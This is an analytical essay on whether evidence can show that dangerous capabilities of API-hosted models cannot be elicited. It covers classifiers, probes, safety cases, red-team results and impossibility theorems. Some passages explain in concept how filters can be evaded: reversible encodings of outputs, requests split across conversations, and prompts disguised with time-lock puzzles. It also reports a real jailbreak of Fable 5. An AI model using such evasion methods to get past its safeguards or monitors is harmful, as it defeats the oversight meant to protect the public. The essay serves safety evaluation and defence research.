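# What evidence would justify claiming that a dangerous capability cannot be elicited through an API

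## Models behind an API and the safeguards around them

An API (application programming interface) lets people use an AI model without having a copy of it. They send text, images or code over the internet to the company that runs the model, and its servers send back an answer. The model's weights stay on those servers. They are a very large file of numbers, produced by training, that determines how the model turns an input into an output. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American developers, offer their strongest public models this way.

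Some of these models could help a person do serious harm, including two that are on general release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. In its *System Card* (2026), which reports its tests of the model, Anthropic judges that Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra can, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

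The companies defend these releases by claiming that users cannot elicit the dangerous help. Eliciting a capability means getting the model to show or use it through whatever inputs, tools or training the access allows. A safeguard is any measure that keeps users from obtaining harmful help. The companies are therefore claiming that other people, some of them clever and well funded, will fail to elicit this help, and even defining good evidence for that claim takes some work.

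### The path of a request

When a user asks a hosted model for help growing a dangerous virus, the request comes from an account, and how much the developer knows about the person behind it varies widely. In OpenAI's trusted access programmes, organisations and, for cybersecurity, individuals can prove who they are to get more permissive treatment. A business that builds its own product on the API may have thousands of customers whom OpenAI has never dealt with. The business can attach an identifier to each customer, so that OpenAI can act against one abuser without cutting off the rest. OpenAI also advises such businesses to check who registers with them, but *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on running models, points out that the platform does not enforce this advice.

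Next a classifier screens the request. A classifier here is a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks or flags harmful ones. Checking every message carefully would be slow and expensive, so developers screen in stages. In OpenAI's system, a fast classifier checks whether the conversation involves biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model compares the response with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. Anthropic's system for cyberattacks starts with a probe, a small detector that works on the model's activations (the intermediate values the model computes while producing an answer). A full language model then examines whatever the probe flags. Probes are attractive partly because they cost less to run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on Google's models, describes monitors that read text as adding significant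 delay and computing expense.

A request that gets through reaches the main model, which has had refusal training, meaning the developer has used feedback from people or other AI models to teach it to refuse harmful requests. This works most of the time. In OpenAI's biology testing, Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safe responses to severe requests and 0.970 for dual-use requests, which can serve both harmless and harmful ends. Anthropic tested a much broader set of harmful requests, covering 16 policy areas and seven languages. Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time on the API without standing instructions, and 99.53% of the time on Claude.ai, where the company's standing instructions accompany each conversation.

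However, these are averages over a fixed set of prompts, while an attacker searches for a jailbreak, an input or method that gets past the model's safeguards. According to the Gemini paper, training alone is not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. This is why separate classifiers on inputs and outputs are now standard for the most capable models.

Some safeguards run while the model is generating its answer, as well as before or after. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI monitors Astra's activations during generation. If they suggest that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check has reviewed it, and the text then either resumes or ends. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a request to Fable 5.1, most Anthropic products pass the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model.

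Review is the last safeguard, and it can take days, whereas a classifier takes seconds. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, in June 2026, it announced that it would keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, in part to catch attacks spread over many requests. At OpenAI, accounts that cross a risk threshold can go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. The company may then put the account on stricter settings, restrict it, or ban it. This approach relies on the hypothesis that one leaked answer would not get biological attackers far, and that they would have to come back repeatedly for troubleshooting suited to their own situation. That seems plausible, but if a single good answer were ever enough, a ban would come too late.

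All of these checks miss some harmful requests and flag some benign ones, and the developer chooses the balance. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes setting the classifiers to flag many requests that are probably benign so that they miss fewer harmful ones. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk, tested Astra with its safeguards and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. SecureBio decided which requests should be refused, so some of the 17% that Astra wrongly allowed by that standard may reflect a disagreement about the standard. The answers that get through can also differ a lot in how dangerous they are.

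### What the developer controls

Because the weights are on its own servers, the developer can change nearly everything in this path after release without asking anyone. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and researchers at Amazon found a way past its safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. On June 12 the US government, which had learned of the researchers' report, put the model under export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everybody. Over roughly the next two weeks it trained a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and it restored access on July 1. A developer can also loosen safeguards after release.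 Anthropic later rewrote and retrained Fable 5's biology classifier so that it would block harmless work less often.

Hosting also lets a developer offer one set of weights in several forms. Each form, with its own safeguards, is an access configuration. Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Mythos has looser safeguards and Anthropic reserves it for vetted users. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for Anthropic's November models. OpenAI can make Astra refuse more requests from an account that looks risky. Differences between configurations can be easy to overlook. For example, OpenAI has a monitor that watches for Astra acting beyond its user's instructions, separate from the system that looks for misuse by the user. This monitor does not run on one of the company's APIs, and on another it cannot always connect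 separate requests into one history. A test of Astra in one access configuration therefore does not automatically apply to the others.

API safeguards no longer apply once the weights are published or stolen. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on rented or private hardware, where the developer cannot ban accounts, run classifiers, see logs, or patch or recall the model. Refusal training remains in the weights, but the holder can remove it with further training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, therefore distinguishes defences that stop bad actors from reaching dangerous capabilities through the intended API from those that stop them from stealing the model. Any claim about what users can elicit through an API assumes that the defences against theft have worked.

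### The parts of a safety case

Justifying the claim that safeguards are sufficient takes more than a list of them. The nuclear power and aviation industries use safety cases for this, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adapts the format to AI, divides it into four parts, and illustrates them with an imaginary model behind an API.

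The objective is the condition the system must meet to count as safe enough. In the sketch, the probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million per year. The argument is a hierarchy of claims that together imply that the objective is met, for instance that catastrophe would require one of certain capabilities and that the model has none of them. The evidence supports the individual claims. In the sketch, it includes capability test results, a report by outside red-teamers (people permitted to attack a system to find its weaknesses) and a forecast of how much better people will get at using the model after release.

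The scope sets the conditions under which the argument is valid, including who has access and which safeguards are running. In this case, the hypothetical model is open to anyone with a free account, and an AI assistant flags suspected abuse to staff. The scope also limits how long the case applies. It allows for one year of expected progress in prompting and in the software around the model, and for a stated amount of further training. Once these allowances are used up, the developer has to write a new case.

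No test of a chatbot can measure a risk of one in ten million a year, so a claim that the risk is that low must rest almost entirely on argument. Buhl and colleagues offer their sketch of a safety case only as an illustration and do not claim that a case like it would be sound. Under this format, a system counts as unsafe until the argument for its safety is persuasive, and the argument must reach a conclusion about outcomes. "We tested with the best available methods" describes a process, and someone still has to explain why passing those tests makes catastrophe unlikely. Critics in older industries have complained that safety cases give false assurance because adequate ones are very hard to write and hard to review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

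### Inability and safeguards

A developer can fill in the argument in two ways. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model lacks the capability and so could not cause the harm. In a safeguard argument, the developer accepts that the model has the capability but claims that safeguards keep users from accessing it. Shah and colleagues draw the same distinction and call a safety case of the second kind "red teamed", because its evidence comes mainly from red teaming.

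Inability arguments and safeguard arguments call for opposite test conditions. To show inability, testers want every safeguard off, because a refusal can look like ignorance. They therefore prefer a helpful-only model, a version that answers every request. OpenAI gave SecureBio such a version of Astra, and SecureBio ran its capability tests with the production classifiers off. To support a safeguard argument, testers need to attack the system with every safeguard on, as a user would encounter it. A high score on a weapons-related test defeats an inability argument but not a safeguard argument, which starts from the premise that the model has the capability.

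For a single release, a developer can rely on safeguards against one threat and on evidence of limited capability for another. In biology, OpenAI relies on safeguards against a novice who wants to make a known pathogen. For the graver threat of an expert designing a new one, it cites tests on which Astra fell short. In one, which involved predicting how mutations change the function of a human protein, Astra's best score was 0.40, below OpenAI's provisional threshold for concern of 0.60. Anthropic likewise judges, "with some uncertainty", that its model cannot replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. If either company is wrong about the graver threat, it may be left with safeguards that it did not design for expert users.

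Until 2025, developers could rely mostly on inability arguments. Buhl and colleagues, writing in October 2024, expected safety cases for the models of that time to rest on them. This visibly changed in July 2025, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a browser and run code. The company chose to treat it as highly capable in biology and chemistry and switched on the matching safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice. By the autumn of 2026, some capabilities were no longer in doubt. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates Astra "Critical", the top level of the company's scale for cyber capability. Nobody can make an inability argument for the cyber skills of such a model, so its general release depends on the safeguards.

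### When nobody finds an attack

Much of the evidence for a safeguard argument comes from failed attempts to break the safeguards. Before the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, reusable methods that work on most harmful requests in a domain. They found none in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, made progress towards one in a brief test. Three days after the launch, the government responded to the Amazon report. Anthropic says the report is compatible with the test results because the Amazon technique was narrow, and weaker models could find the same flaws and produce the same demonstration. That may well be right, but it also means the 1,000 hours supported a smaller claim than a casual reader of the announcement might have inferred, since failing to find a universal jailbreak doesn't rule out narrower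 ones.

AISI classes a red team's failure to elicit a dangerous capability as negative evidence, which merits trust only if there are positive reasons to think that the team was capable and had strong incentives to succeed. Shah and colleagues call it naive to infer "nobody else can" from "we could not misuse it", since a real attacker may put in far more effort. They propose giving the red team advantages that an attacker would lack, such as full knowledge of the defences.

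The tests of Astra suggest that such advantages matter. OpenAI's internal testers, who could see the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company put mitigations in place. Four private firms, which had less access than the internal testers but more than customers, found no jailbreaks that met the severity criteria. The comparison is rough, because the firms may have tested a system that OpenAI had already repaired, or may have applied a stricter standard. Still, the firms' results alone would have made the safeguards look stronger.

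If a red team reports no attack, the developer should multiply the odds that one exists by the chance that the team would have missed it. Suppose a developer is 95% sure that a universal jailbreak exists and thinks its red team had an even chance of finding it. The odds drop from 19 to 1 to 9.5 to 1, so the developer should still be about 90% sure. These numbers are invented, but the high starting point is not far from what companies believe. OpenAI thinks it likely that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model built on deep learning, and Anthropic calls preventing them completely "likely impossible". Both say that they aim instead to make attacks slow and costly to find.

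A failed search can be relevant to that aim even when it does little to show that no attack exists. But it covers only the hours that particular people spent, with particular tools, on one configuration of a system that the developer may change next week. If they find nothing, what is that evidence of, and how strong is it against someone with more time, more money or a better idea?

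## What "cannot be elicited" can mean

How much a failed attack proves depends on what the developer is claiming. "Users cannot elicit this capability" could mean that no input will ever produce the dangerous help, or that attackers will get it so rarely that the harm stays small.

### Four readings

Taken literally, "cannot be elicited" means that no input, however long or strange, will get the dangerous help out of the model. A single success refutes the claim, no matter how much time or money the attacker spent.

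A developer might instead claim only that no universal jailbreak exists. Universal jailbreaks deserve special attention partly because they spread. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* that attackers can share a string that works with many different requests. But the developer's claim offers little reassurance if a narrower jailbreak gets the model to answer the one question that matters most. Studies also differ on how many requests a method must unlock to count as universal, so the claim means little unless the developer specifies that number.

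The bounded claim is that stated attackers, with a stated budget, access and period, succeed with at most a stated probability. It can be true even if jailbreaks exist. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) recommends a similar kind of claim on mathematical grounds. It proposes replacing a requirement that a system never output X, where X is defined by its meaning or effect, with a tolerated error rate under a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary.

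Finally, the developer might claim that the expected harm from misuse stays below some threshold. Shah and colleagues, for example, aim to show that misuse risk is "tolerably low". *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sketches an argument that a model with safeguards does not raise the risk of a large-scale harm above a set level. It gives the developer one month, an admittedly arbitrary figure, to notice a growing risk and change the deployment before the risk crosses the threshold. On this reading, attackers may succeed fairly often, provided that few of them could turn the help into damage. The developer has to combine attackers' chance of success with their number and the damage each could do. Amer and colleagues note that a low error rate on ordinary traffic is no substitute for this calculation, because adversaries look for the errors.

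If the absolute claim is true, the other three follow. Apart from that, the order from strong to weak is only rough. A bounded claim about attackers with $10,000 can be true even if a universal jailbreak exists, provided it costs $5 million to find. A bounded claim can also be true while the expected harm is far too high, because many people are trying.

### The bounded claim, term by term

Written out, the bounded claim is that for every attacker $a$ in class $A$ who spends at most $B$ over period $T$ through access configuration $C$,

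$$\Pr[\,a \text{ obtains help of quality } q \text{ with tasks } H\,] \le \varepsilon.$$

For example, a developer might claim that someone with a biology degree and no jailbreaking experience has at most a 1% chance of getting correct instructions for all 20 listed steps in growing a known virus if they spend up to $10,000 over three months on the public chat. Changing any of these terms produces a different claim.

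| Term | In the example | Changed to | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$, attackers | Biology graduates new to jailbreaking | Professional red-teamers | Much harder to defend, since skill at attacking the model now counts |
| $B$, budget | $10,000 | $1 million | The attacker can hire help, automate the search and replace banned accounts |
| $T$, period | Three months | Three years | The claim now covers attack methods that nobody has invented yet |
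| $C$, configuration | Public chat | Fine-tuning service | The attacker can train the model, so tests of the chat prove little |
| $q$, quality | Instructions a specialist would call correct | Hints a specialist would call partly useful | Vague or incomplete leaks now count as successes |
| $H$, tasks | All 20 steps | Any one of the 20 | One leaked step is now enough |
| $\varepsilon$, probability | 1% | 0.01% | A hundred times stricter, and the developer needs far more trials to support it |

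To define "every attacker", the developer has to specify what attackers know at the outset as well as how skilled they are. If a jailbreak exists, someone who already knows it needs only one message to succeed, so if $A$ included every conceivable person, the bounded claim would be nearly as strong as the absolute one. A claim about people who must find their own jailbreak may become irrelevant within a month if somebody posts one online.

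The probability in the formula also applies to each attacker separately. If 1,000 people each have a 1% chance and their attempts are independent, about ten will succeed, and the chance that all of them fail is about one in 23,000. In practice the attempts aren't independent, because the first person to succeed can tell the rest. The probability per attacker also differs from the probability per message. Emde and colleagues imagine a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one bad answer a year, which requires a failure rate of roughly one in a billion per request.

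Few published results specify every term. Anthropic's outside testing of Fable 5 had a budget of 1,000 hours and a target of finding a universal jailbreak, but the result doesn't include the probability that an attacker would succeed with 2,000 hours. Estimating $\varepsilon$ from trials in which almost everyone fails is a separate statistical problem.

### Could anyone prove the absolute claim?

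Testing cannot show that no input will elicit a capability. Some models accept a full library shelf of text in a single prompt, and Vassilev (2025) notes in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that there are not enough resources on Earth to try every string of that length. A developer would need a mathematical proof instead. Since 2023, several groups have published theorems that seem to rule out such a proof, but each theorem rests on assumptions that a real service may not meet.

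Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, consider the model alone, without filters. They treat it as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a harmful one. Refusal training shrinks the starting weight of the harmful component, $\alpha$, but they assume that it stays above zero. Each sentence of a prompt then acts as evidence about which component the text came from. A sentence typical of the harmful component multiplies its odds by roughly $e^{\beta}$, where $\beta$ measures how different the two components are. It follows that some prompt of

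$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\delta}+\log 4\right)$$

sentences makes the model behave almost as badly as its harmful component, with $\delta$ as the remaining gap.

The logarithm helps attackers because they need only slightly longer prompts to elicit much rarer behaviour. Suppose the harmful component starts with a weight of two in a billion and $\beta$ is 5, values within the range that Wolf and colleagues estimate for Meta's Llama models. Four sentences bring the odds to about even, and a fifth makes the harmful component about 150 times likelier than the other. If the harmful behaviour were a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need only one or two more sentences.

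They also tried this on a chat version of Llama 2. They trained a copy to show the unwanted side of a trait, such as agreeableness, and fed text from the copy to the original model. The original drifted towards the copy's behaviour within about three sentences, and a standing instruction meant to prevent this delayed it by about one more sentence. However, the test scored attitudes, one sentence at a time, and it is much easier to get a model to voice a nasty attitude than to write a long and correct laboratory protocol.

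The theorem does not apply to behaviour that the model has no chance of producing, such as giving a recipe it never learned. Wolf and colleagues say the result covers any behaviour with some finite probability, but the proof also needs the harmful component to stay distinguishable from the rest however long the text runs. They suggest that limiting prompt length could in theory protect a model, though that seems of little practical use if a few sentences are enough to elicit the behaviour. The more important gap is that the theorem does not estimate how much effort an outsider would need to find the prompt. The proof builds the prompt by sampling from the harmful component, which an API user cannot see, and the experimenters had a model whose weights they could retrain. The theorem also does not account for any classifier that might catch the prompt or the answer.

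### Limits on filters

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that filters which judge text by its meaning have limits of their own. In one argument, they take any program and construct a second one that runs the first and then, if the first ever finishes, does something harmful. A filter that could always tell whether the second program is harmful could also tell whether the first one finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every program. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the result does not strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory, inputs and outputs.

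Amer and colleagues work out exactly where this limit lies. If a model can produce every finite string, a filter that blocks all forbidden outputs and passes all permitted ones exists only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. Once the developer caps the length of outputs, there are finitely many of them and a perfect filter exists in principle, though no general method will construct it. Even without a cap, a developer can block every harmful output by blocking everything, or by releasing only answers from a vetted list. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed pattern of ordinary use, some finite list would cover almost all the permitted traffic, though users whose harmless requests are not on the list would get no answer. The theorem rules out a filter that makes no mistakes of either kind, but the absolute claim only requires a filter that blocks every harmful output.

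Glukhov and colleagues have a second argument that does work for outputs of limited length. Suppose the model will encode its answer in any reversible code the user describes, and the filter receives only the encoded answer. If a forbidden answer is still forbidden when encoded, then any output that looks harmless could be a forbidden one, because every pairing of permitted strings with forbidden ones is a possible code. Since the filter cannot determine which code was used, it must pass everything or block everything.

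This holds only if the filter sees nothing but the output. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the strict result does not cover filters that examine the request and the answer together, and that they did not consider methods that read the model's internal state, such as Anthropic's probes and OpenAI's activation monitors. The result also requires a model that follows arbitrary coding instructions accurately, an assumption that was doubtful in 2023 and is much more realistic now.

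A third problem is that, even with a perfect filter, a user can request harmless parts in separate conversations and assemble them into something harmful. Glukhov and colleagues use ransomware as their example. The user has to know how the parts fit together, which is a real obstacle for a novice but hardly one for an expert. No filter that looks at one conversation at a time can solve this, so Glukhov and colleagues recommend borrowing access controls and user monitoring from computer security. Reviewing an account's whole history might reveal the pattern, but by then the user may already have the parts.

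### Hiding a request from a weaker filter

The most rigorous of these results comes from cryptography, and concerns a filter that has less computing power than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, rely on time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. In the standard version the solver must compute

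$$r^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

where $n$ is the product of two large secret primes. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. Everyone else, by assumption, has to perform $t$ squarings one after another, and extra machines do not help.

The attacker encrypts a harmful request with a key that can be found only by solving the puzzle. The result looks like random bits. A program that writes innocent prompts makes random choices, such as which of several likely words to use next. The attacker uses the encrypted bits to make those choices, so the finished prompt is practically indistinguishable from an innocent one. The model recovers the bits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter that must run much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

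A limited budget would not stop this attacker, because writing the disguised prompt takes about as long as writing an innocent one. But Ball and colleagues prove only that there are models no fast prompt filter can protect. They construct such a model for the proof, and admit that its behaviour may be contrived. They argue that weaknesses which look artificial in cryptography tend to turn up in practice, and cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from the Ethereum cryptocurrency network through a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. That is a good reason for caution, but the theorem does not show that any deployed model has this weakness, which remains an empirical question.

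Developers also have defences that fall outside the theorem's assumptions. A filter with as much computing power as the model could solve the puzzle, but it would be expensive, and Ball and colleagues ask who would then make sure that the filter works as intended. Probes work from inside the model, while the theorem concerns filters outside it. A time-lock puzzle hides its message only until someone does the computation needed to solve it, so a reviewer who keeps the logs could decode the request the next day, too late to withhold the answer but early enough to ban the account.

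Ball and colleagues prove a similar theorem for output filters, and theirs holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. But it depends on defining harm so that recognising it requires solving a puzzle. This definition might suit a business plan whose bad effects are very hard to foresee. It fits weapons instructions poorly, because a specialist can often recognise them on reading. Ball and colleagues say that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to determine.

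*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that a defence that rewrites prompts instead of blocking them cannot give similar rewrites to similar prompts, leave every safe prompt unchanged and also make every output safe. Because similar prompts get similar rewrites, a defence that changes nothing inside the safe region can change nothing at its edge either, and under further conditions some prompts just beyond the edge stay unsafe. A classifier that blocks prompts outright avoids this problem because it treats nearly identical prompts on either side of its cut-off completely differently. The proof also doesn't cover changes to the model itself.

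### Claims that go further than the proofs

Popular accounts have dropped most of these conditions. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) covers all AI protections, but Ball and colleagues proved only that certain models and filters have this problem.

The broadest statement comes from *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in June 2026. It presents work by Vassilev, a NIST scientist, as a proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. Vassilev adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some truths unproved. He gives one version for prompts of unlimited length and another for finite context windows.

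Vassilev's proof supports a much narrower conclusion, which is that the guardrail cannot verify that no program shorter than a given length outputs a certain forbidden prompt. A filter can block the prompt without knowing the length of the shortest such program. Vassilev also defines the forbidden prompts as the ones that the policy blocks, and his argument goes through them one by one, so it already assumes some way of recognising them. The proof does not show that failing to verify this fact about the prompt lets the prompt past the guardrail. A service that refused every message would be useless, but it would be a finite guardrail that no prompt could defeat.

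The practical advice in NIST's announcement is sound even without the theorem. Vassilev recommends constant red teaming and updates, along with preparation for quick recovery. The goal is to make finding a new exploit take more resources than attackers have, which amounts to a bounded claim with the emphasis on $B$.

### What certified defences guarantee

Some researchers have proved that particular attacks must fail. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) starts with attacks that add meaningless tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a harmful request. Its procedure, erase-and-check, deletes tokens from the end one at a time, runs a safety filter on the full prompt and every shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker has added no more tokens than the procedure deletes, one of these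 versions is the harmful request alone. So if the filter catches that request, the procedure will also block the disguised one, whatever tokens the attacker chose.

With Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues certify that their system detects 92% of a set of 520 harmful prompts even when an attacker adds strings of up to 20 tokens, and it correctly passes 97% of safe prompts. The 92% is the filter's accuracy on the plain requests, so the other 8% get through without any attack. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rephrases the request or spreads it over several conversations.

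Computing time rises quickly as the guarantee gets broader. If the extra tokens can be anywhere in the prompt, the procedure has to try every combination of deletions. Even with a small, fast classifier as the filter, allowing for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt, compared with a hundredth of a second for a single check.

Later certificates have the same basic limit. SmoothLLM, another early defence, randomly changes characters in a prompt and pools the responses. Its guarantee assumed that an attack always fails once enough characters change, but *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds in practice and that success rates instead fall gradually. The paper proposes a probabilistic guarantee fitted to data from known attacks, which depends on new attacks weakening in the same way. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for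 LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, cut the success rate of one family of automated attacks on Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2%. Their proof covers only prompts within a certain number of changes from a given prompt, so it does not cover an attacker who writes a completely different one.

Emde and colleagues get a guarantee that holds for every possible prompt, which is closer to the absolute claim. They pair a large model with a small "guide" model trained only on text about one permitted subject. The large model proposes an answer, and the system releases it only if the guide also finds the text reasonably likely. Because the guide never sees the prompt, the attacker has no direct way to influence it. For any prompt $x$ and any answer $y$ of $N$ tokens, the probability that the system gives that answer satisfies

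$$M(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} \cdot R \cdot G(y),$$

where $G(y)$ is the guide's probability for the answer, $k$ controls how far the two models may disagree, and $R$ is the number of attempts allowed.

In a test on medical questions, the bound was below one in ten billion for 95% of the off-topic answers. But requiring stricter bounds reduces usefulness. The large model alone scored 73.4% on a medical benchmark. When Emde and colleagues required a bound of one in 100,000 on every off-topic answer in their test set, the score fell to 66.7%, and at one in ten billion it fell to 47.7%.

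Each bound also applies to only one exact string of text. A dangerous recipe can be worded in a vast number of ways, and Emde and colleagues say that adding up the bounds for all forbidden answers is intractable. The method also doesn't suit a general-purpose assistant. A system that must discuss virology needs a guide trained on virology, and such a guide would probably assign high probability to dangerous virology too. The method can keep a customer service bot from discussing weapons, but it would struggle to separate harmful from harmless content within the same science.

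### Which readings evidence can support

Nobody has proved the absolute claim for a general-purpose model behind an API, or that it must be false for every useful system. A single successful elicitation would refute the absolute claim, but failed attempts offer little support for it because even a million of them leave almost all inputs untried.

The claim that no universal jailbreak exists is a little easier to test. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic expects to prevent such jailbreaks completely, so a failed search is much better evidence that they are hard to find than that none exist. The effort needed to find one belongs in a bounded claim.

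A developer can test a bounded claim fairly directly by recruiting people who resemble $A$, giving them $B$ to spend on configuration $C$, having specialists grade what they obtain against $q$ and $H$, and counting the successes. But a test of any size leaves two gaps, because the claim covers every attacker in the class, including people more inventive than the participants, and the rest of period $T$, during which somebody may publish a new method.

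A claim about expected harm has the same gaps, and it also depends on facts that tests of the model cannot establish, such as how many people want to build a weapon and how many of them would fail for other reasons. The tests can still provide one input, the attackers' chance of success. They can also show that this chance is higher than the developer assumed, although a single success is compatible with an $\varepsilon$ of 1%, and a success by someone outside $A$ or over budget may not count against the claim.

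## Which successful attacks refute the claim

A counterexample is an event that could not happen if the claim were true. A single success refutes the absolute claim that the capability cannot be elicited, but only a method that works on as many requests as the developer's definition of "universal" requires refutes the claim that no universal jailbreak exists.

The bounded claim rarely has a counterexample in this strict sense, because it allows for some successes. Evidence against it comes from a success rate that is too high. Suppose a developer claims that each attacker in some class has at most a 1% chance of success, and ten of them try independently. Even if the claim is true, at least one may succeed up to 10% of the time, so one success is only weak evidence against it. Two or more would succeed at most about 0.4% of the time, so if that happens, the developer should probably give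 up the claim. A claim about expected harm is even harder to refute with a single attack, because the attack matters only if it changes the estimate of how often attackers succeed or how much damage they do.

To refute the claim, a reported success must also work on the access configuration the claim covers, and its output must provide dangerous help. Someone who gets a harmless answer past an overcautious classifier has found a jailbreak but has not elicited a dangerous capability.

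### Hard cases

Sometimes a tester gets a correct and dangerous answer once and never again. Model outputs are partly random, so this can happen even if nobody has changed the system. One such answer refutes the absolute claim. It also counts as a full success against the bounded claim, which concerns whether an attacker obtains the help, not how often. It is not evidence that a universal jailbreak exists.

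A tester who reports that an attack "cannot be repeated" may also just have given up early. If a prompt works once in 1,000 attempts, someone who retries it 20 times has a 98% chance of failing every time. A program that sends it 5,000 times will almost certainly succeed, unless the developer bans the account first. The expected harm depends on how much one answer helps an attacker. If OpenAI is right that biological attackers need repeated troubleshooting, one answer helps them fairly little. But one unknown flaw in widely used software could be enough for a serious cyberattack.

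Another difficult case is a jailbreak that gets past the refusal but makes the model less competent, so the attacker doesn't fully elicit the capability. Testers can measure the loss by giving the same tasks to the jailbroken model and the helpful-only version. If the helpful-only version gets 18 of 20 laboratory steps right and the jailbroken model gets 6, the attack refutes a claim that no step can be elicited, but not a claim that the whole procedure can't be. A study that counts every non-refusal would still record a complete success. Whether the method counts as a universal jailbreak depends on whether the definition requires correct answers.

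An attack that extracts an answer already in textbooks refutes the absolute claim only if the developer promised to withhold public information too. The answer adds to expected harm only if it gives uplift, meaning that it raises the attacker's chance of causing harm. A virologist gets no uplift from a passage she could have looked up, but a novice might, because finding the right passage and knowing what to do when a step fails can be most of the difficulty. Public availability is therefore not a sufficient defence. A developer making a bounded claim should choose the listed tasks by comparing what the same attacker could do with and without the model.

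Finally, researchers who find a jailbreak often announce the result, send the details to the developer and keep the prompts private. A true report refutes the absolute claim even if the prompts are never published. But outsiders have to rely on the researcher, who has some reason to exaggerate, or the developer, who has some reason to play the finding down. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, he writes that, in FAR.AI's experience, developers listen but dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable for fixing it and do not guarantee that they will act.

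A government institute could rerun an attack whose prompts were withheld, have specialists grade the answers, and publish the grade without the method. It would need to run the attack before the developer patched the system. The researcher could also disclose how many hours the search took, what it cost and how much experience the team had. For the bounded claim, these details are more useful than the prompts because they let outsiders tell whether the success falls inside the claim.

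### The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, after one such report from Amazon's researchers, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the version that has fewer safeguards and is for vetted partners.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter to Anthropic that it needed a licence to export the models anywhere or provide them to any foreign person, as reported in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Reuters described the concern in its headline, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Lutnick referred to "diversion risks" in a post announcing the end of the controls,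 quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

Other statements link the controls to a jailbreak. On June 12 Anthropic said it understood that the government believed it had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and that officials had so far given the company only verbal evidence. David Sacks, the White House AI czar, then confirmed the link publicly. He said the administration "reluctantly" imposed the restrictions because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not cooperate in resolving the "jailbreak", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. These statements are good evidence that the bypass prompted the controls, even though the official language was about diversion. The two grounds are compatible, and worry about diversion may better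 explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users had no need to bypass Fable's safeguards.

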